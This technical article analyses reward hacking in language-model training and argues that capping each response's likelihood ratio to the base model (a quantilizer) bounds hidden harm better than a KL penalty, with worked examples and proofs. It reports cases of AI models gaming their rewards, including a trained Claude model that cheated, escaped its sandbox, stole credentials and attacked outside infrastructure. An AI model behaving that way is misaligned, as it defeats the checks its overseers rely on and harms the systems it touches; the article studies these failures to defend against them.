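# Capping the likelihood ratio to the base model as a defense against reward hacking

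## Reward hacking and two ways to keep a model close to its base

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It arises in language models because developers train them on scores, and no score captures exactly what the developers want. One family of defenses keeps the score but limits how far training can move the model from its starting point, however well a new behavior scores. The usual limit is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities have shifted on average. A stricter, less common alternative is a hard cap that prevents any response from becoming more than M times as likely as it was before training. The two methods differ in what they can guarantee about undiscovered flaws in the score and in how much useful learning they prevent.

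### Training on a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and it answers by sampling from those probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to imitate text, then usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, some procedure scores them, and training shifts probability toward the ones that scored well. Researchers call the resulting distribution over responses the model's policy.

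The score can come from a learned reward model or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model then scores responses. With verifiable rewards, a program checks a final answer or runs tests on submitted code. Both kinds of score are proxies for what developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and unit tests as a proxy for working code.

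The proxy reward r(y) is the score that training maximizes for a response y. The true reward is the value people care about, which nobody observes directly. The hidden cost is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, studies the average hidden cost over a policy's responses and notes that a constant hidden cost does no harm, because a proxy that rates every response one point too high still ranks them correctly. Hidden cost causes harm when it is specific to particular responses, especially ones with high proxy reward.

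OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents an unusually clear case of reward hacking. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI had trained that personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style, but this proxy overrated creature words. When staff compared outputs for the same task with and without those words, the reward favored the outputs with them in 76.2% of the audited datasets. As mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI also found many creature words in the data it used for later training, so the habit could pass from one model to the next. It eventually removed the reward signal and filtered the data.

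Reward hacking can have more harmful results than goblins. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 hackable production environments. The model learned to cheat in training. In simulated security evaluations, it then broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. They write that the industry lacks a general solution.

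### Measuring how far a model has moved

The base model, π0, is the model just before reward training. (The term often means a model fresh from pretraining, but here the model has usually learned from example answers as well.) If π is the trained model, the likelihood ratio of a response y is π(y)/π0(y), the probability of the whole response under the trained model divided by its probability under the base model. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Training code computes it that way, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

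A cap M requires

π(y) ≤ M · π0(y) for every response y.

The KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the trained model's own responses:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π0(y)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the prompt is to write a sorting function, a program grades the code for correctness and speed, and only four responses are possible. A is broken, B is correct but slow, C is correct and fast, and D tampers with the timer. Two training runs start from the same base model.

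| Response | Proxy reward | True reward | Base | Model 1 | Ratio | Model 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: broken | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B: slow | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C: fast | 2 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 2 |
| D: tampers | 4 | −6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.02 | 2 |

For Model 1, the KL divergence from the base is 0.30·ln 0.6 + 0.25·ln 1 + 0.36·ln 1.5 + 0.09·ln 9 = −0.153 + 0 + 0.146 + 0.198 ≈ 0.19 nats. The same calculation gives 0.17 nats for Model 2, so by this measure the two models have moved about equally far from the base. But the largest likelihood ratio is 9 for Model 1 and 2 for Model 2, so only Model 2 satisfies a cap of M = 2.

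The average proxy reward is 1.33 for Model 1 and 1.29 for Model 2, so a developer watching the score and the KL curve would probably pick Model 1. But Model 1's average true reward is 0.43, worse than the base model's 0.67, while Model 2's is 1.09. These numbers were chosen to favor Model 2, which would look worse if the hidden cost were on C instead. They still show that a modest KL divergence, because it is an average, can include a large change in the probability of one rare response. A cap M on the likelihood ratio also limits the KL divergence to at most ln M, since an average never exceeds its largest term.

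### Penalty, budget and the optimum

A KL penalty puts a price on distance. Training maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where E is the average over the trained model's responses and β is the charge per nat. A KL budget fixes the quantity instead: it allows any policy within K nats of the base and takes the one with the highest proxy reward.

The penalty has an exact optimum. Define

π\*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

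where Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln(π\*(y)/π0(y)) + β·ln Z. Put this into the objective, and the π0 terms cancel:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

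Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. They also show that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response (or responses, if several tie), even if the reward is perfect. A KL penalty therefore preserves variety even when there is no reward hacking to prevent.

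The likelihood ratio at the optimum, exp(r(y)/β)/Z, matters for reward hacking because it grows exponentially with the proxy reward and has no preset limit. In the sorting example with β = 2, the probability of tampering rises from 1% to 4.5%, the KL divergence is 0.12 nats and the average true reward is 0.78, a small improvement on the base. With β = 1, tampering rises to 15.6%, the divergence is 0.58 nats and true reward falls to 0.27.

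Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. How far a fixed β lets the model move from the base therefore depends on the scale of the rewards, and a large enough error in the reward can outweigh the penalty for a large move. A budget limits the distance whatever the rewards are. The two methods are otherwise closely related. If the optimum at some β lies K nats from the base, it has the highest proxy reward of any policy within K nats, because a policy in that range with a higher proxy reward would also score higher on the penalized objective.

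Developers can also adjust the penalty's weight, β, during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes a variant that doubles β when the divergence after an update exceeds 1.5 times the target and halves β when it falls below two-thirds of the target, though it measures divergence from the previous policy rather than a fixed base. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models adjusted β more gently to reach a target distance from the reference model. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for training models to repair programs, still adapts β toward a KL divergence of 0.1 from a frozen reference. Lambert describes adapting β as the exception now, since most recipes use a small fixed β or no KL term.

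### Why the base model is the reference

Training is meant to change the model, so staying close to the base model would be an odd goal in itself, but two facts about the base make it useful.

The base model rarely produces the exploits. In simulations by Qi and colleagues, the checkpoint they used to start the hackable training never carried out an unauthorized attack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on training with verifiable rewards, shows that a KL bound implies a low probability of hacking only when the bound is small and the reference model itself has a low probability of hacking. The penalty limits the size of the change, whatever its direction.

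The other fact is that developers fit the reward model on responses that resemble the base model's own, so its predictions deserve most trust on such responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers some indirect support. In that paper, periodically moving the reference model forward worked better than weakening the penalty around the original one, and the paper's explanation is that the penalty kept the policy where the reward model was accurate. This explanation is an interpretation of a training result, not a direct measurement of where the reward model erred. It also suggests that the policy needs to stay where the reward model is accurate, and that closeness to the base model is a convenient proxy for this.

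Neither fact is a law. Wahi warns that a proxy can have a large error close to the base, and that a small shift can then concentrate probability on it. The goblins give a sense of scale. A rise of 175% is a factor of 2.75, which a cap of M = 3 would have allowed. (The figure compares ChatGPT before and after a launch, not a model with its own base, so this is only a rough guide.)

### What training recipes do now

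The original version of GRPO, an algorithm that many developers use to train reasoning models, put the KL divergence from a reference model directly into the training loss (*DeepSeekMath*, 2024). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps this term but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes training a production coding model with a KL term.

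Others have dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removes it from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets the penalty's coefficient to zero for agents that work through the command line. Lambert, a co-author, adds that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

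The argument for dropping the penalty is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, a view Lambert holds. The comparison is plausible, but a test suite is also a proxy, and often a poor one. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their 14,601 generated tasks, it judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, another 10.9% leaked the answer, and only 7.7% were clean. Training on the repaired set raised the score on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench Lite, from 59.8 to 65.6, which they attribute to fewer shortcuts.

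Training methods that still use a KL penalty often do so for reasons other than preventing reward hacking. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a small penalty early on because without one the policy's entropy, a measure of its variety, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that when sampling ran well behind the updates, two ways of implementing the penalty kept training stable, but training was unstable with two other ways and with no penalty.

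Many newer recipes limit how far the model being trained can move from the copy that generated its responses, rather than from the base model. In large runs, one copy of the model generates responses on software built for speed while another copy, on different software, receives the updates. The two copies can assign different probabilities to the same token, and this mismatch can make training fail. GLM-5's recipe therefore ignores any token whose probabilities under the two systems differ by more than a factor of two. Ivison and colleagues discard tokens based on an estimated divergence between the copies. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps a KL term and also discards low-scoring responses when the current policy has drifted too far from the one that sampled them. PPO's clipping, which limits how much a single update gains from changing a token's probability, is a similar constraint.

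Some of these rules cannot ensure that the model stays close to its base, even though they resemble caps on a likelihood ratio, because the sampling policy changes during training. A thousand updates can each stay within bounds and still leave the model very far from the base. The published objectives of GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and TMax do not cap the likelihood ratio of a whole response to the base model. The best policy under such a cap is a quantilizer, which samples from the top-scoring fraction of the base model's own responses.

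Suppose developers do not know where the reward is wrong, and know only that the base model seldom does much harm. Whether they should use a cap in these recipes then depends on how much hidden harm training can add in the worst case under a cap, compared with a KL penalty or budget, and on how much true reward each limit gives up.

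## The best policy under a hard cap

A cap limits the probability of every response to M times its base probability. To maximize average proxy reward, a developer should raise the probability of the highest-scoring response to its limit, then do the same for the next highest, and continue down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

No other policy does better. Suppose that under some policy a response x is below its ceiling while a lower-scoring response z has positive probability. Moving a small probability δ from z to x keeps the policy within the cap and raises the average proxy reward by δ · (r(x) − r(z)), so the original policy was not the best one. Only the policy that fills from the top allows no such move (ties can be broken either way without changing the average proxy reward).

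The filled responses each have M times their base probability, and their probabilities now sum to 1, so their base probabilities sum to 1/M. The best policy under the cap therefore samples from the base model restricted to the top 1/M of its probability mass, ranked by proxy reward. This is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M. A quantilizer with q = 1 copies the base model, and as q shrinks it approaches a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response the base model can produce.

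### An example with ten responses

Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, numbered by proxy reward, and the base model gives the best-scoring ones rarely.

| Response | Proxy reward | Base | M = 4 | Ratio | M = 10 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
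| 5 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With M = 4, the first four responses reach their ceilings and use up 0.80 of the probability. Response 5 has a ceiling of 0.40, but only 0.20 remains, so its ratio is 2. With M = 10, the ceilings of the first three responses sum to exactly 1, so those responses take all the probability. The average proxy reward is 4.37 for the base model, 7.48 with M = 4 and 8.70 with M = 10.

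Always giving response 1 would score 10, but its ratio would be 50. In a real language model, the ratio for always giving one long response would be far larger, because any particular long response has a tiny base probability. A cap of any ordinary size therefore forces the policy to spread its probability over many responses.

### Taylor's cost constraint

Filling from the top answers the question of how to get the most proxy reward out of a given cap. Taylor's reason for wanting a cap in the first place was a condition on costs. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. The condition is that, for every such cost,

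Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(y) · c(y).

The trained model's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base model's, whatever the cost is. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, sampling from the top 10% multiplies the expected cost by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% by at most 100. Developers don't have to identify the cost beforehand, which makes the condition attractive for reward hacking, where the costs that matter are the ones they failed to foresee.

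This condition is equivalent to the cap M = 1/q. One direction is immediate, since if π(y) ≤ M · π0(y) for every response, then multiplying by c(y) and adding up gives the inequality. For the other direction, suppose the cap fails at some response y\*, so that π(y\*) > M · π0(y\*). Define a cost equal to 1/π0(y\*) on that response and zero everywhere else. The base model's expected cost is π0(y\*) · 1/π0(y\*) = 1. The trained model's is π(y\*)/π0(y\*), which is more than M. So this cost violates the condition. (If π0(y\*) is zero, a cost of 1 on y\* does the same job, because the base model never incurs it and the trained model sometimes does.)

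The second half of the proof implies that only a cap guarantees this protection against every possible cost. A limit on the average log-ratio might happen to produce a policy that meets the cap, but if it doesn't, the policy multiplies some possible cost by more than M.

Together with the filling argument, this gives Taylor's optimality theorem. Among all policies that meet the cost constraint, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward. A commenter in the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* argues that the important part of the work is this theorem rather than the general idea of staying near a safe policy, which ordinary RLHF already does with its KL term. This seems right. The theorem shows that a cap is the correct way to stay close to the base model when the developer knows nothing about the cost except that its expected value under the base model is bounded.

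MIRI presents quantilizing as a formal version of "satisficing", or looking for a good enough action instead of the best one. A common objection to satisficing is that an agent can reach its threshold by building a powerful maximizer to do the work. This is less of a problem for a quantilizer, which can do this often only if it is already fairly common in the base distribution. If the base model does it once in a million times, a cap of 10 allows the quantilizer to do it at most once in a hundred thousand.

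### The adversary's choice

In 2016 Taylor restated the problem as a game. The developer knows the proxy reward r and knows that it is accurate to within k on average under the base model. Writing v(y) for the true reward,

Σ π0(y) · |r(y) − v(y)| ≤ k.

The developer picks a policy. An adversary sees the policy, but not which response it will produce, and then picks the true reward, subject to this limit, to minimize the policy's average true reward.

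The adversary never makes a response better than its proxy reward. Doing so would use up part of the error allowance and help the developer. All the error therefore goes into hidden costs, c(y) = r(y) − v(y) ≥ 0, whose average under the base model is at most k. The policy's expected hidden cost is

Σ π(y) · c(y) = Σ [π(y)/π0(y)] · [π0(y) · c(y)].

The terms in the second brackets add up to at most k, so the adversary is in effect dividing a total of k among the responses. Each unit placed on a response adds that response's likelihood ratio to the expected hidden cost. The adversary does the most damage by placing all of k where the ratio is largest. The expected hidden cost is then k times the largest ratio, which is at most M · k under a cap of M.

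With M = 4 and k = 0.1 in the example, the adversary can put a hidden cost of 5 on response 1, which the base model gives 2% of the time, so the average cost under the base model is 0.1. The quantilizer gives response 1 8% of the time and loses 0.4 on average. A hidden cost of 1 on response 4 uses the same allowance and does the same damage, since response 4 also has a ratio of 4. The same cost on response 5, whose ratio is 2, does half as much damage. The damage from a given allowance depends only on the ratio, not on the response's score or rarity in themselves, and a quantilizer has the same ratio on every response it uses, except perhaps the one at the cutoff.

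For any policy whose largest ratio is M, the guaranteed true reward is its average proxy reward minus M · k. The quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward for that M, so some quantilizer always maximizes this guarantee. Diffractor's *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a later post that credits this result to Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy, derives the same formula as a special case of a more general theorem. It also explains why the policy must sample at random. An agent that prepares for the worst of a set of possible utility functions gains by randomizing, because the error might be in exactly the response it would otherwise always choose. It would gain nothing by randomizing if it had a single known utility function.

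That also shows how pessimistic the game is. A developer with a trustworthy probability distribution over the errors could calculate the expected true reward of each response and always give the response with the highest. The quantilizer is for a developer who lacks such a distribution and prefers not to assume one.

Responses that the base model never gives are a separate danger, because the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad without using any of its allowance. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) encounter the same problem in a game where a required correlation between the two rewards limits the adversary. A cap removes the danger because it limits the policy's probability of giving a response to M times the base model's, which is zero for these responses.

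### Choosing q

A larger M raises the average proxy reward, but it also raises the worst-case loss, M · k. The M that best balances the two depends on k and on how steeply the proxy reward rises among the base model's best responses.

Let t be the proxy reward at the quantilizer's cutoff, and let

e(t) = Σ π0(y) · max(r(y) − t, 0)

be the average amount by which the base model's responses exceed it, counting those below the cutoff as zero. Every response above the cutoff has M times its base probability, so the quantilizer's average proxy reward is t + M · e(t). Subtracting the worst-case loss gives

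guaranteed true reward = t + M · (e(t) − k).

Raising M improves the guarantee when e(t) is greater than k, and lowering M improves it when e(t) is less than k. As M rises, the cutoff rises and e(t) falls, so the best cap is the one at which e(t) = k. The guarantee at that cap is t.

With k = 0.1 in the example, the balance comes at t = 7.7, which lies between the scores of responses 3 and 4 and corresponds to M = 10. The formula for the average loss gives the same value, 8.70 − 10 × 0.1 = 7.7. No policy of any kind can guarantee more, because an adversary could lower the true reward of every response scoring above 7.7 to 7.7. This would reduce the average reward under the base model by exactly 0.1, and no response would then be worth more than 7.7.

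| Average error k | Best M | Top fraction q | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.02 | 10.00 | 9.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 8.70 | 7.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 7.23 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.75 | 5.29 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.37 | 0.37 |

At k = 0.01, the best quantilizer always gives response 1. Once k reaches 3.37, the gap between the base model's average score and its lowest score, the best choice is to use the base model unchanged. Taylor's version of the game also lets the developer do nothing for a reward of zero, which is better when k is above 4.37.

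The best cap depends on the slope of the proxy as well as on k. If every proxy reward in the example were half as large and k stayed at 0.1, the best cap would fall from 10 to 5, because moving up the ranking would gain half as much at the same risk. There is no reason to move up the ranking if the proxy is flat.

In practice the weak point is k. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyze a simple model of a language-model judge that is accurate on typical responses but overrates a few rare ones. The base model gives these bad responses with a small total probability ε. Their true reward is −1, but the judge gives them γ. It correctly scores good responses at zero. The judge's average error, k = ε · (1 + γ), can be tiny, yet training hard enough against the judge still moves nearly all the probability onto the bad responses. If ε = 0.001 and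 γ = 1, then k = 0.002, and a cap of M = 10 limits bad responses to at most 1% and the expected gap between the judge's score and the true reward to at most 0.02.

But a developer doesn't know in advance that k is 0.002 and has to estimate it. Someone who checks 500 of the base model's responses has about a 61% chance of seeing no bad ones. They would then estimate k as zero, which by the formula above means no cap is needed. The estimate would be even less reliable if the bad responses were rarer and much worse. Choosing k is therefore partly a judgment about harms that don't appear in the sample, and it would be prudent to set k well above the error measured in any sample.

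### When the proxy also underrates responses

Taylor's game limits the average size of the error. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses a weaker limit, under which the quantilizer's advantage depends on what else the developer knows.

Carey defines a robust reward problem by the available actions, an explicit reward (the proxy), a set of possible implicit rewards, and a distribution of human demonstrations, which corresponds to the base model. True reward is the sum of explicit and implicit reward, so a harm the proxy misses is a negative implicit reward. The demonstrations are "k-adequate" if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still do it properly when demonstrating. The task is to find the policy with the highest worst-case true reward over all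 the possible implicit rewards for which the demonstrations are k-adequate.

The condition applies to the net average, so it can hold despite large hidden harms if large hidden benefits offset them. This makes no difference when the proxy never underrates anything, as in Taylor's original setting, where the guarantee is the average proxy reward minus k/q and quantilizing is optimal.

Now let hidden benefits be as large as b. Add b to every hidden cost, so that none is negative. The shifted cost averages at most k + b under the base model, hence at most M · (k + b) under the capped policy. Taking b away again leaves an expected hidden cost of at most

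M · k + (M − 1) · b.

The extra term can be much larger than the first. In the ten-response example with k = 0.1 and b = 1, a cap of 10 now has a worst-case loss of 10, and its guarantee falls from 7.7 to −1.3. The best cap drops to about 2.2, which guarantees 5.04. Quantilizing is still optimal and still beats copying the base model, which guarantees 4.27, but it has lost most of its advantage.

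Suppose instead that no hidden cost can exceed L, while hidden benefits can be as large as they like. Always giving the top response then guarantees its proxy reward minus L, which is 10 − 2 = 8 in the example if L = 2. The quantilizer with M = 10 guarantees only 8.7 − 2 = 6.7, because the adversary can put the full cost on every response it uses and balance the average with benefits on the responses it discards. If L = 6, maximizing guarantees 4, and copying the base model, with 4.27, is better. Carey shows that one of these two extremes always gives the best guarantee. (The theorem as worded puts the worst case below both guarantees. The proof supports only the claim that no policy can beat the larger one, which is enough for the conclusion.)

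Maximizing can guarantee more than quantilizing even without hidden benefits. With L = 2 and k = 0.1, the top response still guarantees 8, while the quantilizer with M = 10 guarantees 7.7. The bound M · k is uninformative once it exceeds the largest possible harm. A developer who knows both limits can replace M · k with a sharper measure, conditional value at risk.

Carey proves that if errors can be positive or negative and have no bound, every policy except the base model has an unlimited worst-case loss. Any other policy gives some response more often than the base model does and some other response less often. The adversary can put a hidden loss on the first and a hidden gain on the second, sized to cancel out under the base model. With M = 10, a hidden loss of 20 on response 3 and a hidden gain of 10 on response 10 average to zero for the base model. The quantilizer gives response 3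 half the time and never gives response 10, so it loses 10 on average. Multiplying both errors by a thousand keeps the base model's average at zero but raises the quantilizer's loss to 10,000. The result also applies to policies trained with a KL penalty.

These results are consistent with Taylor's game, which also allows errors of either sign, because k counts something different there. If k is the average overrating under the base model, with no credit for responses the proxy underrates, then the quantilizer's loss is at most M · k, since unexpected benefits can only reduce it. In the last example, k defined this way is 0.05 × 20 = 1 rather than zero, and M · k is 10, exactly the loss. A developer who wants to rely on the bound must therefore estimate harm without subtracting benefits, so it isn't enough to observe that the base model does fine overall.

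### Keeping the harms and losing the benefits

Taylor raised the practical version of this problem as an objection to quantilizers. Ordinary actions may have very large consequences, both good and bad, through chains of effects too long for anyone to follow. A base policy might do a lot of hidden harm and an equal amount of hidden good, and so look harmless on average. A quantilizer could keep or multiply most of the harm while losing the good. MIRI lists this among the approach's known weaknesses, along with poor behavior in repeated games.

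For a less exotic case, suppose a grader scores code on speed. Some of the base model's slower programs include checks that prevent serious failures, and some of its faster ones silently corrupt data. In the base model, the benefit of the checks might offset the harm from the corruption. A quantilizer that selects for speed would discard many of the checks and produce up to M times as much corruption.

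The cap doesn't prevent the loss of benefits that the proxy fails to reward, because it sets a maximum for each likelihood ratio but no minimum. In the ten-response example, M = 10 eliminates seven responses that made up 90% of the base model's output, along with any unrewarded benefits they had. Mixing in the base model some of the time would help. If the policy followed the base model for half its responses and the quantilizer for the other half, it would keep at least half of every unrewarded benefit but give up half of the gain in proxy reward.

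The objection is more serious for some tasks than others. When a program grades short, self-contained answers, most of the errors that matter are probably overratings, caused for example by a leaked answer or a weak test, and few responses do large amounts of good that the grader misses. Taylor's original assumption that there are only hidden costs is then a fair approximation. The assumption is much less plausible for an agent that acts in the world over weeks. For such an agent, the average overrating under the base model could be very large, in which case the formula for the best cap implies that M should be close to 1.

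## What each limit guarantees in the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance and insurance, gives the exact worst case under a cap, whereas Taylor's M · k is only an upper bound. CVaR at level α is the average of a quantity over its worst fraction α of cases. For an insurer, the CVaR of claims at α = 0.05 is the average size of the largest 5% of claims. A related measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), gives the exact worst case under a KL budget.

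### CVaR and the cap

Let X(y) be any number assigned to each response y, such as its hidden cost. CVaR is the average of X over the top α of the base model's probability, with responses ranked from the largest X down. If a response would take the total probability past α, only the part that fits counts.

In its "dual" form, CVaR is the largest average of X that any policy can reach if no response becomes more than 1/α times as likely as under the base model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the expectation under a worst-case perturbed distribution. The limit on the perturbation is the same as a cap with M = 1/α.

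Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, give a short proof. Write E0 for an average over the base model's responses and Eπ for an average over the policy's. For any number b and any policy under the cap,

Eπ[X] = b + Eπ[X − b] ≤ b + Eπ[max(X − b, 0)] ≤ b + (1/α) · E0[max(X − b, 0)].

The last step holds because the cap limits each response's probability under the policy to at most 1/α times its probability under the base model. Let b be the value of X at the cutoff for the worst fraction α. The right-hand side then equals the average of X over that fraction, which is the CVaR, so no policy under the cap can have a higher average X. A policy that samples only from that fraction reaches this bound.

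When X is the proxy reward, CVaR is the highest average proxy reward a policy can get under the cap, and the quantilizer is the policy that reaches it. In the ten-response example with M = 4, CVaR is 7.48, the average over the top quarter of the base model's output. When X is the hidden cost, CVaR is the highest average hidden cost a policy can have under the cap. This maximum holds for every training algorithm and every proxy because it depends only on the cap and the costs.

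In the sorting example from the introduction, the base model tampers with the timer 1% of the time, and each instance does a hidden harm of 10. Over the worst half of the base model's responses, the harm averages 0.2. No policy with M = 2 can do more harm than that on average, and Model 2 does exactly that much because tampering also had the highest proxy reward. When the proxy ranks the most harmful responses first, the policy that maximizes proxy reward under a cap does as much hidden harm as the cap permits.

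If costs are never negative, CVaR is at most M · k and at most L, the largest possible cost. If a developer knows only k and L, the worst-case loss is the smaller of M · k and L. This explains why maximizing beat quantilizing in the earlier example, where k = 0.1 and L = 2. The worst-case loss stops growing at M = 20, while always giving the top response requires M = 50.

### EVaR and the KL budget

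EVaR at level α is the largest average of X that any policy can reach within ln(1/α) nats of the base model. It has the formula

EVaR = the infimum over t > 0 of (1/t) · ln(E0[exp(tX)]/α),

where the infimum is the lowest value the expression reaches or approaches as t varies.

The proof reuses the identity that gave the optimum of the KL penalty, with X in place of the reward and 1/t in place of β. Let πt be the base model reweighted in proportion to exp(tX). Then for every policy π,

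Eπ[X] = (1/t) · (ln E0[exp(tX)] + KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖πt)).

Within the budget, KL(π‖π0) is at most ln(1/α), and the last term can only lower the total, so every t gives an upper limit on Eπ[X]. Raising t from zero until πt uses the entire budget gives a policy that reaches the limit. If the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the responses with the largest X, the expression approaches that largest value as t grows. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) gives the same pair of formulas for losses and the same worst-case distribution.

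The EVaR of the proxy reward is the highest expected proxy reward a policy can reach within a KL budget, and the policy that reaches it is the optimum of a KL penalty with β = 1/t. Similarly, the EVaR of the hidden cost is the highest expected hidden cost the budget allows. The policy that reaches it raises the probability of harmful responses by a factor that grows exponentially with their harm. In the sorting example, a budget of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lets tampering rise from 1% to about 28%, which gives an expected hidden cost of 2.8, compared with 0.2 under the cap of 2.

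EVaR is never smaller than CVaR at the same α. A cap of M limits the KL divergence to ln M, so the KL budget allows every policy that the cap allows, and a maximum over a larger set of policies can't be lower. The budget also allows some policies that break the cap, because a policy can stay within ln M nats while making some rare response far more than M times as likely. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives the full order, which from lowest to highest is the mean, CVaR, EVaR and the maximum.

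*Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) puts the two limits in a common form that helps explain the difference. Each limit applies a function to the likelihood ratio and averages the result over the base model's responses. For a cap, the function is zero up to 1/α and infinite above it. For KL divergence, it is the ratio times its logarithm, which rises steadily but is never infinite. A KL limit can therefore allow a very high ratio on a response that the base model hardly ever gives.

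The extra room also allows a higher proxy reward. In the ten-response example, a KL budget of ln 4 allows an average reward of about 8.25, compared with 7.48 under a cap of 4, and the top response becomes nearly 16 times as likely as under the base model. A developer could choose a smaller KL budget, but how much smaller it would have to be depends on how rare the exploit is.

### An exploit with a probability of one in a million

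If the base model uses some exploit once in a million responses, a cap of 1,000 limits the trained model to using it once in a thousand.

For a KL budget, let p be the exploit's base probability and s its probability after training. The cheapest way to reach s is to scale up every version of the exploit by the same factor and scale down everything else by another. Any other way costs more, by a general rule called the data processing inequality. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to derive the minimum divergence:

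KL(π‖π0) ≥ s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)).

If p is one in a million and s is 0.55, the first term is 0.55 × 13.22 = 7.27 and the second is −0.36, for a total of 6.91 nats, or ln 1,000. The budget that corresponds to a cap of 1,000 therefore allows the exploit in about 55% of responses.

Making the exploit rarer does much less to help the KL budget.

| Base probability of the exploit | Most allowed by M = 1,000 | Most allowed by 6.9 nats |
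| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a thousand | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 36% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | 27% |

If one exploit is a thousand times rarer than another in the base model, its worst-case probability under a cap is also a thousand times lower. Under a KL budget, the worst-case probability depends on the logarithm of the base probability, so even an exploit with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ could reach about 3%.

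Holding the one-in-a-million exploit to 0.1% would require a budget of 0.001 × ln 1,000 + 0.999 × ln 0.999, or about 0.006 nats. A budget that small would also prevent most useful learning. For example, a good behavior that the base model shows 10% of the time could rise only to about 13%.

A KL limit also gives a weaker worst-case guarantee than a ratio cap at moderate settings. For a model to always show the good behavior, which the base model shows 10% of the time, the KL budget must be at least ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The same budget would allow a policy that uses the exploit about 20% of the time. A ratio cap of 10 lets the good behavior reach 100% too, but it limits the exploit's probability to one in 100,000.

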